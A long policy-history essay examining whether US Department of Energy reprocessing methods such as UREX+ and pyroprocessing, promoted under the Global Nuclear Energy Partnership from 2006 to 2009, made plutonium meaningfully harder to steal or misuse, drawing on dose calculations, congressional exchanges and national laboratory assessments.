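The mixture is about 60 times as radioactive as the plutonium alone by this measure, so the department had some basis for calling it harder to handle. But the threshold is 1,000 millisieverts per hour, about 2,000 times the mixture's dose rate. A thief would have to stay a metre from the ball for around twelve weeks to receive the dose that the threshold rate would deliver in an hour. Ten balls would contain slightly more than a significant quantity of plutonium and give about 5 millisieverts per hour, which is 1/200 of the threshold.

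More than half of the mixture's dose comes from its small amount of curium-244, which has a half-life of 18 years. Fuel reprocessed after five years instead of twenty would therefore yield nearly twice as much curium-244, but this would do little to close a 2,000-fold gap.

The solid metal ball absorbs more of its own radiation than the loose oxide powder that UREX+ would produce. But even if none of the americium-241's main radiation were absorbed, the 89 grams of it in a kilogram of the mixture would give about 0.05 sieverts per hour, one-twentieth of the threshold.

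A Union of Concerned Scientists fact sheet, which Free Press reposted as *Department of Energy Research Shows Technology Does Not Reduce Risks*, includes another estimate for the transuranic mixture that supports the same conclusion. According to the fact sheet, E. D. Collins of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told an American Nuclear Society meeting in November 2005 that the dose at one metre would be less than 1 rad (roughly 0.01 sieverts) per hour. This is a critic's account of Collins's slides, so it deserves less weight than Kang and von Hippel's published calculation, but the estimate came from the department's own programme.

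The extra radiation would matter a good deal to fuel-fabrication workers. Stillman and colleagues report that, to protect its workers, the French MELOX plant limits americium-241 to less than 3 per cent of the plutonium. In Kang and von Hippel's mixture the figure is almost 11 per cent. Piet, Matthern and colleagues therefore assumed that fuel containing americium or curium would need remote-controlled fabrication. Because a worker may spend years near such material and a thief perhaps a few hours, a mixture can be radioactive enough to make a factory expensive but not enough to deter theft. Kang and von Hippel concluded that including the other transuranics increased proliferation resistance little more than a slight dilution with something harmless would.

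### What the lanthanides could add

Argonne's case for pyroprocessing had relied on radiation from the lanthanides. Kang and von Hippel found that only two lanthanide isotopes, cerium-144 and europium-154, emitted enough radiation to be significant compared with the threshold.

Cerium-144 does most of its work through praseodymium-144, a short-lived product of its decay. In newly discharged fuel the pair would give 8.2 sieverts per hour for each kilogram of transuranics, provided all the cerium stayed with them. The dose halves every 0.78 years, so after *t* years it is:

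8.2 × ½^(*t* / 0.78) sieverts per hour

The dose rate from cerium-144 falls to 1 sievert per hour after about 2.4 years and to 0.1 by year five. Europium-154 starts lower, at 2.3 sieverts per hour, but has a half-life of 8.8 years. The later doses come from applying the two half-lives to Kang and von Hippel's starting figures.

| Years after discharge | Cerium-144, if all retained (Sv/h) | Europium-154, if all retained (Sv/h) |
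|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 20 | practically none | 0.5 |

Even in ten-year-old fuel, which was younger than the US average, cerium-144 would add only about 1 millisievert per hour to the 0.5 millisieverts per hour from the transuranics. Argonne's plan to recycle fuel after 100 days had avoided this problem.

Even these cerium figures are high estimates. Kang and von Hippel's hand calculation gave 3.2 sieverts per hour from the praseodymium, compared with 8.1 from the computer code, partly because the code included more of the praseodymium's radiation. With the lower figure, the dose would fall below the threshold after about sixteen months. They also cite estimates that only 10 to 25 per cent of the cerium would stay with the transuranics. At 25 per cent, the dose would fall below 1 sievert per hour within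 ten months of discharge, and at 10 per cent the dose would never reach that level.

Europium-154 would keep a kilogram of transuranics above the threshold for more than ten years if it stayed with them, but pyroprocessing separates it out, a point that Kang and von Hippel credit to Lyman. The product therefore loses the longer-lasting of the two barriers and retains some of the short-lived cerium.

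UREX+1 was different because it was meant to keep the lanthanides, including europium. Lyman inferred a dose of 0.15 to 1 sievert per hour from a classification by David Hill, who directed the department's recycling programme at Idaho National Laboratory. That fits the half sievert per hour that europium would supply in twenty-year-old fuel. This dose is still below the threshold, but it is hundreds of times the dose from UREX+1a, and larger quantities would be more dangerous. Of the water-based versions, UREX+1 had the best claim to a radiation barrier against thieves. It also had the most awkward product, because the lanthanides would have to be removed before making fuel. The fact sheet quotes Collins as warning that adding fission products would significantly raise fabrication and transport costs.

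### The department's answer to Congress

The dispute reached Congress in March 2006, a month after the department announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership with UREX+ as its leading technology. At a budget hearing, Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, cited a scientific analysis that found the dose from the transuranic mixture was about a thousandth of the IAEA's threshold. He asked Samuel Bodman, who had succeeded Abraham as energy secretary, whether he agreed that such material was not really self-protected. Bodman said "No". Markey later asked in writing for the technical basis of that answer.

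In a written reply quoted by Lyman, the department conceded that the plutonium mixture from UREX+ "would not meet the self-protection standard of spent fuel" and that the guarding and safeguards would therefore "need to be stringent". It still considered UREX+ a significant improvement, because the product would be much harder to handle than separated plutonium or the mixed-oxide fuel already in commercial use. Kang and von Hippel's figures support the comparison with separated plutonium on radiation, but they also show that separated plutonium is a low standard to beat.

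Markey had also asked about pyroprocessing, pointing out that the cerium-144 would have decayed before it could protect anything. The department replied that it "would not depend on short-lived fission products for proliferation resistance" and relied on the other transuranics staying with the plutonium, though it had just agreed that their radiation was too weak for self-protection. Markey asked for evidence that the UREX+ product was not useful for weapons, as Bodman had maintained at the hearing. The department had publicly made the same claim to Congress three years earlier, but it now said the answer was classified.

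The reply also argued that radiation barriers dealt only with theft, and that proliferation resistance depended on inspection, export controls and the host country's record. This was closer to the accepted definition than the 2003 claim. The department explained that under the new partnership, only "supplier" countries with strong non-proliferation records would recycle spent fuel, and that most of them already had nuclear weapons.

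## The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, 2006–2009

The department's distinction between countries that would recycle fuel and countries that would not came from an earlier policy. In 2002 and 2003 governments discovered Iran's secret uranium enrichment programme and the black market in nuclear equipment that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had built. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the same kind of plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In February 2004 Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate nuclear export controls, to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Several members objected that a ban might violate their rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Pomper, *US International Nuclear Energy Policy*, 2010). With the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership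 (GNEP), the Bush administration tried to get a similar result by offering something in return.

### Leased fuel in exchange for restraint

Energy Secretary Bodman and his deputy, Clay Sell, announced the partnership on 6 February 2006. As Sell explained in *Announcing the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2006), the transcript of their press briefing, officials had started by picturing the year 2050, with perhaps 1,000 reactors in the world, and asking what technology and rules they would want by then. They proposed to divide countries into suppliers and users of nuclear fuel, and the exchange between them would work roughly like this:

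1. A supplier sells a user an ordinary reactor and leases it the fuel.
2. The user agrees not to invest in enrichment or reprocessing, and sends the fuel back once it is spent.
3. The supplier reprocesses the fuel by UREX+ or pyroprocessing.
4. The supplier makes the plutonium mixture into fuel for fast reactors on its own territory.
5. The remaining waste goes to a repository. Sell left open whether this would be in the supplier's country or the user's.

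Sell and an under secretary of state had just visited London, Paris, Moscow, Beijing and Tokyo to propose this to the countries with the largest fuel industries. He acknowledged that every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Iran, had a right to develop these technologies for peaceful use. He said officials had found arguing about rights unproductive, so they hoped to make leasing attractive enough that a country would not want its own plants.

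Others were working on the same problem. The head of the IAEA had proposed multinational control of the fuel cycle and President Putin had proposed international fuel centres, as Tobey (2006), a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, mentioned in his speech *Minimizing Proliferation Risk in the Expansion of Nuclear Energy*. GNEP was unusual in tying this aim to a return to reprocessing in the United States, which had to be justified separately.

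### The case for ending US restraint

Bodman told reporters that recycling spent fuel without producing separated plutonium was "the whole idea behind it". Sell said, "We stopped reprocessing because the technology of that day separated plutonium." France, Japan, Russia and Britain had carried on, he said, and the world now had more than 200 tonnes of separated civil plutonium. On this account, American restraint had not stopped other countries from reprocessing, and new chemistry had removed the reason for that restraint.

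Lyman disputed both points. The Carter administration had known about Civex, a proposal to leave plutonium impure, and had kept its policy anyway. He also thought the policy had worked better than Sell said. At least six countries that had reprocessing plants or firm plans for them in the late 1970s later gave them up: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Italy, Sweden and West Germany. In 1980 the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation forecast that the world would separate 885 tonnes of civil plutonium by 2000, but the actual figure was about 300 tonnes.

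US policy does not fully explain that difference. *Reprocessing Revisited*, an April 2008 article by Lyman and von Hippel, reports that reprocessing abroad cost utilities about ten times as much as storing the fuel. France, Britain and Russia had between them lost, or were about to lose, 13 of their 14 foreign customer countries. Breeder reactors had also failed to spread. There is a stronger case for crediting American diplomacy with particular outcomes, such as France's agreement not to ship reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea.

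At the briefing, a Wall Street Journal reporter asked whether mixing the plutonium with other elements made a weapon impossible. Sell said it made one "dramatically more difficult", because of the radioactivity and the quantity of material. Later a radio reporter asked whether the UREX+ product could be used in a bomb. Sell again mentioned its radioactivity and bulk, but this time he relied mainly on two other arguments, that only existing fuel-cycle states would have the plants and that the most important benefit was burning the material in fast reactors.

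### Lyman's dilemma

A few months after the launch, Lyman argued that the partnership's two promises undermined each other. It promised that only fully trustworthy states would operate reprocessing plants and that the new technology would greatly reduce the risks of reprocessing. He saw no need for proliferation-resistant plants if only trustworthy states would run them, and no good reason to deny the technology to everyone else if it reduced the risks so much. South Korea and others working on similar methods were unlikely to understand why they should give them up. He concluded that nobody really believed the technology was proliferation-resistant and that the department was using the term as a brand.

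The argument does not fully support that conclusion. Resistance is a matter of degree, so a mixed product could be worth having in a trusted country, where the government might change or thieves might take the material, and still be too easy to convert for the plant to be exported safely. An official could consistently hold both views, but only by claiming a modest benefit, and the department had told Congress in 2003 that UREX would make plutonium unusable for weapons. A modest benefit would also be a weak reason for the United States to start separating plutonium that it was otherwise leaving in spent fuel. The House Appropriations Committee, in a 2007 report quoted by Pomper, called the claims of resistance "unpersuasive and largely contradictory".

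Governments without fuel plants could see that new nuclear programmes were expected to do without them while other states kept theirs running. At a treaty meeting in May 2009, Egypt's delegate asked whether this meant the states that kept their plants were irresponsible, or whether the same activity was irresponsible for some countries and responsible for others.

Officials had three answers to the question of why trusted states needed resistant technology, or why other states would do without it.

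According to Lyman, proponents said privately that the technology would protect against theft. Such protection would be useful in any country, but the radiation figures do not support the claim, as the Department of Energy had conceded to Markey in 2006. The department's own rules also required operators to guard separated neptunium and americium as if they were weapon-usable uranium, so adding them to plutonium would hardly reduce the security needed. In public, the department had promised protection against more than theft, with a fact sheet that listed the new recycling technologies among the means of keeping nuclear material from both "rogue states and terrorists".

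This answer fared even worse when compared with leaving spent fuel alone. American spent fuel contained about 500 tonnes of plutonium in a form that was very hard to steal. Lyman estimated that guarding this plutonium once it was separated would cost about $1 billion a year, roughly ten times the cost of keeping the fuel in dry storage. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that plants separate all the plutonium before reactors use any. But even a much smaller separated stock would be something new for the United States to protect.

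Existing plutonium stocks were a better reason why trusted states would need the technology. In November 2005 Bodman had said that the department's overarching goal was "a global norm of no separated plutonium". France, Japan and others were producing pure plutonium every year, and they might switch if the United States developed something better. Japan began testing its Rokkasho plant with spent fuel soon after the GNEP launch, although it already had more than 40 tonnes of plutonium. The tests were to separate about four tonnes more, and at full capacity the plant would separate about eight tonnes a year. But Lyman saw no sign that the department was doing anything about such programmes.

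The administration later moved further from Bodman's norm. France, Japan and Russia were reluctant to join a partnership that threatened their existing technology, and Pomper reports that Washington won France over by accepting current methods with fairly minor changes. Lyman and von Hippel, citing an interview with the head of France's atomic energy commission, write that in May 2007 the United States stopped opposing the indefinite use of PUREX by other countries. By September the partners were promising facilities "that do not separate pure plutonium". A plant could meet this condition by leaving some uranium in the plutonium. These changes would not reduce the amount of plutonium the partners had already separated.

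Finally, the partnership offered to lease fuel to user states. If leasing was a better deal than owning a plant, a user state would have no commercial reason to want one, however proliferation-resistant it was. This answers the second half of Lyman's dilemma, but it gives proliferation resistance almost no role in the arrangement. The most attractive part of the offer was the promise to take spent fuel away, which the suppliers were unwilling to do. France and Britain sent reprocessing waste back to their customers. Officials in Washington hoped that Russia would keep other countries' waste, but two months after the launch a spokesperson for Russia's nuclear agency said it was interested only in fuel that Russia had supplied or that came from Russian-supplied reactors. Lyman and von Hippel thought domestic politics would prevent the United States from accepting foreign waste too.

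Some evidence suggests that incentives could persuade states to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Pomper reports that Bahrain, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed memoranda with the Bush administration pledging not to seek plants for either. The Emirates later accepted a binding prohibition in their nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Washington offered them access to American nuclear trade, and the agreement allowed them to send spent fuel to France or Britain. None of these arrangements required UREX+. Jordan's pledge looked less firm by 2009, when Jordanian officials reportedly wanted to keep the option of enrichment open.

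### Signs of spread and signs of restraint

Critics predicted that US support for reprocessing would encourage others to take it up. Their best evidence was a plan by the French state company Areva. In mid-2006, Lyman reports, Areva announced that it would develop a new generation of reprocessing plants for export to at least a dozen countries, possibly including Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa. An Areva official said GNEP had "boosted" the plan's prospects. Areva claimed the plants would be proliferation-resistant because they would extract plutonium and uranium together, a change that Lyman considered meaningless.

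Lyman wrote that such a plan would have been unthinkable before the GNEP announcement. The official's remark supports some connection between the two, but a company with plants to sell had a strong incentive to present its plans as fitting American policy. Lyman described an intention to export and mentioned no order from any of the countries on the list. Areva's negotiations to sell a full-scale plant to China were further along, but China already had nuclear weapons and was building a pilot reprocessing plant.

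The reaction of uranium producers is better documented, although it mostly concerned enrichment. Enriched uranium sells for more than natural uranium, so a promise never to enrich would have limited countries with large deposits to the less profitable part of the business. In an April 2008 comment, *Failure of GNEP strategy*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials said it had been unclear from the start why Australia or Canada would accept this. Canada, by then a member, had apparently secured an arrangement that would let it build an enrichment plant.

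Pomper says that the American effort in some ways backfired. Argentina, Canada and South Africa declared an interest in enrichment to avoid being shut out later, and Australia publicly considered it. South Africa, which had enriched uranium for its former weapons programme, refused to join GNEP. The country's nuclear programme director called control over its own uranium and fuel supply "a sovereignty issue". However, Pomper is describing the effect of Bush's whole policy, including the proposed ban on exports, so the reaction cannot be attributed to GNEP alone. Declaring an interest in enrichment is also far short of building a plant.

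Objections of this kind changed the partnership's terms. In a radio address twelve days after the launch, Bush had said that user countries would agree to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. This commitment was central to the original plan, but the statement of principles that governments signed in September 2007 was non-binding and omitted it. Under the statement, members "would not give up any rights". According to Lyman and von Hippel, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine had insisted on this, with enrichment in mind. Dennis Spurgeon, the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, confirmed that the United States was not asking anyone to promise never to enrich or reprocess.

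Membership grew once countries no longer had to give anything up to join. By the end of February 2008 the United States had 20 partners. Sixteen of them had no nuclear weapons, and eight of those 16 did not yet have a nuclear power plant. Of the eight that did, only Japan still reprocessed its fuel or had it reprocessed abroad. Membership eventually reached 25, well short of the 46 that officials had hoped for.

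Lyman and von Hippel saw no non-proliferation reason to persuade 15 such countries to choose reprocessing over storage. Their description gives the signatures too much weight, since a government with no reactors was not choosing a reprocessing plant by signing a non-binding statement. It could have wanted help with its first power station, and two of the partnership's three working groups dealt with training, infrastructure and smaller reactors. South Korea was a more serious case, because it was seeking US consent to pyroprocess its spent fuel and had joined a partnership that endorsed advanced recycling. Carter Savage, a Department of Energy official, told Physics Today for *DOE urged to proceed more deliberately with global plan* (2008) that GNEP did not require members to renounce reprocessing, but also did not oblige anyone to give South Korea the technology.

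By 2009 the partnership had led Washington to relax its own position on reprocessing but had not secured the restraint it was designed to achieve. Lyman's larger prediction, "a global reprocessing free-for-all", had not come true, but GNEP was too short-lived to test it properly. The United States never built the plant that was supposed to set the example, and the high cost of reprocessing continued to discourage other countries whatever Washington said.

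Other measures, which did not rely on making plutonium harder to use, did more to restrain the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The G8 countries adopted a moratorium on new transfers in 2004 and renewed it each year. Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where some experts had earlier suggested building national enrichment plants, were acquiring shares in a Russian centre that would sell them fuel without giving them access to the technology.

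### A commercial plant before a demonstration

The partnership began with support from the Republican-controlled US Congress, which had added money to the Advanced Fuel Cycle Initiative and ordered a competition for recycling sites. In March 2006 the Department of Energy (2006) made $20 million available for studies of possible locations, as Congress had directed.

The department first planned to demonstrate UREX+ in an engineering-scale plant, larger than a laboratory experiment but smaller than a commercial facility. It abandoned this step within months. Lyman and von Hippel report that UREX+ would not be ready on the department's schedule and that industry had advised officials to build something more conventional. In August 2006 the department asked companies about a commercial plant that could treat 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about as much as all US power reactors discharged.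 It would have been the world's largest reprocessing plant and, by one estimate, would have cost at least $20 billion.

A plant of that size had to use technology that was nearly ready. Spurgeon said he would consider any process that did not separate pure plutonium, including Areva's COEX (co-extraction). COEX was a variant of PUREX that left the plutonium mixed with an equal amount of uranium. It was similar to co-processing, which Congress's auditors had concluded in 1979 was not a major step against proliferation by states. A 2007 Argonne report, which Lyman and von Hippel quote, called the description of COEX as proliferation-resistant "debatable", because most fuel chemists would know how to separate the two metals.

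By October 2007 the department had a two-stage plan. A COEX plant would open between 2020 and 2025 and supply mixed-oxide fuel to existing reactors. The more advanced methods, which had justified the programme, would follow, probably not before 2050. The first stage was roughly the French system, although at the launch less than two years earlier Sell had said that GNEP did not involve mixed-oxide fuel and that the United States disagreed with France about it.

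The directors of the national laboratories objected in a letter to Bodman, even though their laboratories had developed the new methods and stood to gain from a large recycling programme. Robert Rosner, who ran Argonne, said at a conference in 2009 that the directors had considered recycling in ordinary reactors a mistake on technical grounds. One of the directors, Steven Chu, became President Obama's energy secretary.

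### The outside reviews

The department had commissioned a review by the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences. In October 2007 the council's committee agreed unanimously that GNEP should not go forward and that a less aggressive research programme should replace it. According to Pomper, the committee saw no urgent need for commercial recycling because it was not clear that the country would require a second repository. The committee also found that the technology was not mature, that engineers would need many years to prove that the new transuranic fuel worked safely in a reactor, and that recycling would cost far more than storing the fuel after a single use.

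In an April 2008 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) said it thought that building commercial plants quickly would lock the Department of Energy into modified versions of existing technology, with much smaller benefits for waste and proliferation than advanced methods promised. It did not expect industry to invest enough to spare taxpayers most of the cost. The original plan was also flawed, because the department would have built its demonstration plant before developing the fuel the plant was supposed to supply. GAO recommended developing and testing the fuel first.

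Physics Today reported on a congressional hearing that April. Robert Fri, who had chaired the National Research Council's committee, said the department was wrong to think that building early would save time and money, and that doing so would close off better options. John Grossenbacher, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, replied that the world had ended up with oil at more than $100 a barrel by waiting until the economics looked right before investing in new technologies. His argument was a reason to pay for research, which Fri's committee also supported, but it was less persuasive as a reason to start building a plant whose fuel did not yet exist. One industry estimate put the cost of the recycling and fuel plant at $16.6 billion, and the department's goal for Yucca Mountain would also require 40 to 75 fast reactors.

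Both reviews dealt mainly with timing, cost and technical readiness. GAO also said that the fast route would be less proliferation-resistant than the department had advertised, but it did not settle how much resistance the advanced processes would provide if built.

### Funding and cancellation

Congress gave the programme less than the administration requested in each of its three budgets. The figures are in millions of dollars. The 2007 figures cover GNEP as a whole, and the later ones cover its technical programme, the Advanced Fuel Cycle Initiative. The full GNEP request for 2008 was slightly larger, at $405 million according to Physics Today. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

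| Fiscal year | Requested | Provided | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 250 | 167 | 67% |
| 2008 | 395 | 179 | 45% |
| 2009 | 302 | 145 | 48% |

By these figures the administration asked for $947 million in total and received $491 million. Even so, the programme received more each year than the $80 million the initiative had in 2006, before GNEP. Congress was willing to fund research but objected to construction. Democrats had taken control of the House in January 2007, and that June the Appropriations Committee criticised the department's plan as rushed, poorly defined and expensive. It wanted a credible estimate of lifetime costs before it would support a major new programme. The final law for 2008 provided no money to build demonstration or commercial facilities.

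The department then asked mainly for research funds and left the larger decisions to the next president. Shortly before the November 2008 election it published the *Draft Global Nuclear Energy Partnership Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2008), a review of nearly 1,000 pages that federal law required before the department could commit to a new fuel cycle. The department still preferred recycling but no longer proposed any particular plant or site. Its analysts found that recycling would reduce the space needed in a deep repository but would produce more of other kinds of radioactive waste and generally involve more transport, with its health risks. They considered only recycling methods that did not separate pure plutonium. The National Nuclear Security Administration drafted a companion assessment of how the options would affect proliferation.

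On 15 April 2009 a department spokeswoman confirmed that the Obama administration had ended the domestic part of GNEP, including any near-term recycling plants or fast reactors. The department cancelled the environmental review in June. Research continued, and the 2009 funding law directed it towards waste reduction and "proliferation resistant fuel cycles".

The international partnership continued after the American programme ended. Energy ministers met in Beijing in October 2009 and agreed on a new vision and a possible new name, and in 2010 GNEP became the International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation. The original plan had not settled what user countries should do with their spent fuel, and one of the partnership's working groups had taken up that question.

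## What government studies of the claim found, 2008–2013

In 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that works to stop nuclear proliferation, drafted an assessment of GNEP. No law required one, but the department had produced similar assessments for other nuclear projects and wanted one alongside the environmental review when it decided the programme's future. The programme ended before the department made that decision. By then, government specialists had publicly assessed the claim of proliferation resistance, and national laboratory teams presented more detailed studies in 2009.

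### The 2008 draft assessment

The administration's analysts assessed how well each possible US fuel cycle would serve American non-proliferation policy, and what risks the technology itself posed. They took the policy to have four aims: limiting the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants, reducing the world's stock of separated civil plutonium (then about 250 tonnes), promoting less risky reactors and fuel cycles, and improving inspection. Because the department had not chosen specific plants or sites, they relied more on expert judgement than on calculation.

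The nine alternatives fell into three families. In a once-through cycle, reactors use fuel once and the spent fuel goes to a repository. Full recycling, GNEP's long-term goal, removes all the transuranics from spent fuel and burns them in fast reactors. Partial recycling returns some transuranics to other kinds of reactors and leaves the rest in the waste. One partial-recycling option was DUPIC, which interested South Korea and Canada. It turns spent light-water reactor fuel into fuel for heavy-water reactors without separating the plutonium.

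| Factor | Once-through | Full recycling | Partial recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk inherent in the technology | Lowest | Highest | Highest, except DUPIC |
| Attractiveness of the material for weapons | Lowest | Highest | Highest, except DUPIC |
| Cost and difficulty of safeguards | Lowest | Highest | High |
| Reduction of plutonium stocks | None | Potentially significant | Possible, except with DUPIC |
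| US ability to offer fuel services abroad | Lowest | Highest | Intermediate |

GNEP's preferred option received the worst rating on each of the three technical factors. The analysts wrote that removing the fission products greatly lowers the barriers to theft and misuse, even if the plant never separates pure plutonium. On purely technical grounds, they preferred the once-through cycle. They thought keeping the plutonium mixed with other elements offered very modest protection against misuse by the host state, since any government running such a plant would already have most or all of what it needed to finish separating the plutonium. They also warned that even a research or engineering-scale plant could separate tens to hundreds of significant quantities a year.

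The case for recycling therefore depended on the last two rows of the table, and mainly on fuel services. Without transuranics, the waste would fall to the toxicity of uranium ore in about 500 years instead of more than 250,000. The analysts hoped this would make Americans more willing to accept other countries' spent fuel, since taking it back was the most attractive part of GNEP's leasing offer. They admitted that public acceptance and political feasibility were both uncertain.

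Like the earlier case for saving repository space, this argument supported removing the transuranics but not keeping them mixed. The analysts also saw that recycling could make matters worse if recycled fuel cost more than fresh uranium fuel. Utilities would avoid it and plutonium would pile up, as it had in Britain, which held about 100 tonnes with no agreed way to use or dispose of it. They did not name a preferred fuel cycle, leaving policymakers to decide how to weigh each factor.

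### Six laboratories and four groups of products

The draft included early results from a closer comparison of the reprocessing methods. *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (Bari, Cheng and colleagues, 2009), presented at a conference in Tucson that July, reported the findings. The team came from a private contractor and six national laboratories, including Argonne, which had developed both UREX+ and pyroprocessing, and Idaho, where pyroprocessing was in use. The team therefore had no obvious reason to play down the methods' advantages.

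They wanted to know whether COEX, UREX+ and pyroprocessing were better than PUREX because they did not separate pure plutonium. They used the Generation IV International Forum's method, which works through each case in three stages:

1. Analysts define a threat: diversion, misuse of the plant or breakout by a host state, or theft by a non-state group.
2. They trace the pathways by which that adversary could get plutonium out of the plant.
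3. They judge each pathway by its outcome. Against a state they use the forum's six measures. Against thieves they consider the chance of success, the consequences, and the staff and money needed for protection.

Each comparison began when spent fuel arrived at the plant and ended when the product was ready to leave for a fuel factory. In the state scenarios, the host had no nuclear weapons and had accepted full IAEA safeguards, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Bari and colleagues assumed that every adversary wanted one significant quantity of plutonium and did not consider what would happen after the adversary obtained it.

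The processes fell into four groups according to what they left with the plutonium. The table lists them from lowest risk to highest.

| Group | Processes | What stays with the plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| W | Pyroprocessing, UREX+1b | Uranium, neptunium, americium and curium; in pyroprocessing, some lanthanides too |
| X | UREX+1, UREX+1a | Neptunium, americium and curium; in UREX+1, the lanthanides too |
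| Y | COEX, UREX+2a, UREX+3a, UREX+4a | Uranium; in the UREX+ versions, neptunium too |
| Z | UREX+2, UREX+3, UREX+4 | Neptunium only |

The analysts chose letters from the end of the alphabet to show that all four groups sat close together at the risky end of the scale. They rated group Z as offering essentially the same protection as PUREX against both states and thieves. Group Z includes the UREX+ product that Argonne demonstrated in 2003, a mixture of plutonium and neptunium.

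Bari and colleagues found no very significant differences among groups W, X and Y in resisting proliferation by a state, and only a small advantage over group Z or PUREX. A government with the resources to run one of these plants could fairly easily alter either the process or its product to obtain separated plutonium. Any remaining advantage would depend on how well inspectors could monitor the plant and how quickly they would detect misuse.

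The team estimated that in a breakout a state would need from a few days to a few weeks to convert the plant itself, depending on the technology and assuming that the state had already learned any extra separation steps. The team did not give separate estimates for each process. The estimate is much shorter than the four to five months that Civex's proponents expected in 1978, but their figure was for a different plant and included the time needed to obtain weapons material.

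This delay is useful only if other governments can act before it ends. Inspectors might readily detect the conversion, but the IAEA would have to report it, and governments would have to agree on sanctions or some other response. Bari and colleagues thought that just negotiating a response could well take the IAEA or the UN Security Council at least as long as the conversion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, so a state could finish converting its plant before the notice expired. A delay of a few weeks would help more if governments had agreed on their response in advance, but that would be a political arrangement rather than a feature of UREX+.

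The mixed products offered more protection against thieves, who would face more work, cost and technical difficulty with material from groups W, X or Y than with a group Z product, giving the authorities longer to find them. The size of this advantage would depend on the thieves' skills, equipment and plans, which the team could only assume. All four products fell into Category I, the class that US and international rules require to be guarded most heavily. Even with the lanthanides present, the radiation would be unlikely to stop anyone willing to be injured, which agrees with the earlier dose calculations.

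The study found "only a modest improvement" over PUREX, mostly against non-state groups. Under the forum's definitions, that is mainly a gain in physical protection, although the department had advertised the processes as resistant to proliferation. Bari and colleagues recommended limiting reprocessing to a few states with strong non-proliferation records and developing better safeguards, because some of the new processes would be harder to measure than PUREX. Since the non-proliferation differences were small, they advised choosing among the processes for their value in waste management and fuel services. This lends considerable support to Lyman's complaint about GNEP, because the laboratories were relying on the choice of host country for most of the protection.

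### Scoring the products

The department had also asked its weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, a narrower question, which they studied with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory: how attractive would each product be to someone who wanted a nuclear explosive? In 2006 the department had told Congressman Markey that its evidence on this point was classified. Bathke and colleagues gave an unclassified answer, and weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore agreed that their formula captured the main factors as well as a public formula could.

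The formula combines three properties of a material: the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, the heat it gives off and the radiation dose it delivers. Higher values of any of these lower the score. Bathke and colleagues set the scale using accepted reference points, including the self-protection threshold. Materials that score above 2 are rated "high" and are the ones an adversary would prefer. Scores from 1 to 2 are "medium", from 0 to 1 "low" and below 0 "very low". Bathke and colleagues warned against reading much into differences between scores above 1, because every material in that range could be used in an effective weapon.

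Plutonium with neptunium scored almost the same as PUREX plutonium and was the most attractive UREX+ product. The mixture of all the transuranics, the UREX+1a product that the department preferred in 2006, came next. It scored lower than plutonium alone but still counted as attractive without further separation. Its score also rises as spent fuel ages, because the curium that supplies much of the heat decays, and the United States would have started with old fuel.

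The result most favourable to the claim concerned the lanthanides. Leaving them with the transuranics, as in UREX+1, greatly reduced the score, mainly because they give off so much heat, and made UREX+1 clearly better than PUREX on this measure. For ten-year-old fuel with a typical modern history, a plant would have to retain only about a fifth of the lanthanides to bring the product into the low band. Kang and von Hippel could not have found this effect because they had calculated radiation doses, not heat.

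But the lanthanides would not stay in the product for long. In their July paper, Bathke and colleagues said that operators would "most likely" remove them before making reactor fuel. In *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, a version for a Paris conference that September, Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009) wrote that the lanthanides "must be removed". The low score would therefore apply only to storage and transport between the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory, and if both were on one site, no transport between sites would be needed. Under Argonne's 2006 plan for UREX+1, the material would become attractive again at every reactor site.

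Uranium lowered the score too, but only in large amounts. A blend of uranium and plutonium from ten-year-old fuel would need to be about 80 per cent uranium to reach the low band, and a blend of uranium and the transuranic mixture about 75 per cent. The COEX product would have been only half uranium. Bathke and colleagues scored each mixture as it leaves the plant and did not consider further treatment by an adversary, so a low score is more relevant to thieves with few resources than to a state that owns the plant.

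They found no "silver bullet" and concluded that none of the processes would justify relaxing international safeguards or national security measures. All of them would still need the highest levels of physical protection.

### Replies from the developers

Companies that wanted to build the plants presented their own case. Hesketh, Gregg and Phillips (2009) wrote *Nuclear Proliferation Risk Mitigation Approaches and Impacts* for a team that was led by EnergySolutions, a US nuclear services company, and included the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory. The Department of Energy was paying the team for design work under GNEP. The team proposed NUEX, a process that leaves uranium with the plutonium and can leave neptunium there too.

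Hesketh and colleagues argued that the uranium would force a state to take one more chemical step to obtain plutonium and might make misuse easier for inspectors to detect. Bari and colleagues accepted both points but estimated that the extra step would cause a delay of weeks at most. NUEX's operators could also readily adjust the share of uranium to suit different fuels, which the team offered as a commercial advantage. This weakened the argument, because in a state under suspicion the operators would be working for the government, which could have them lower the share.

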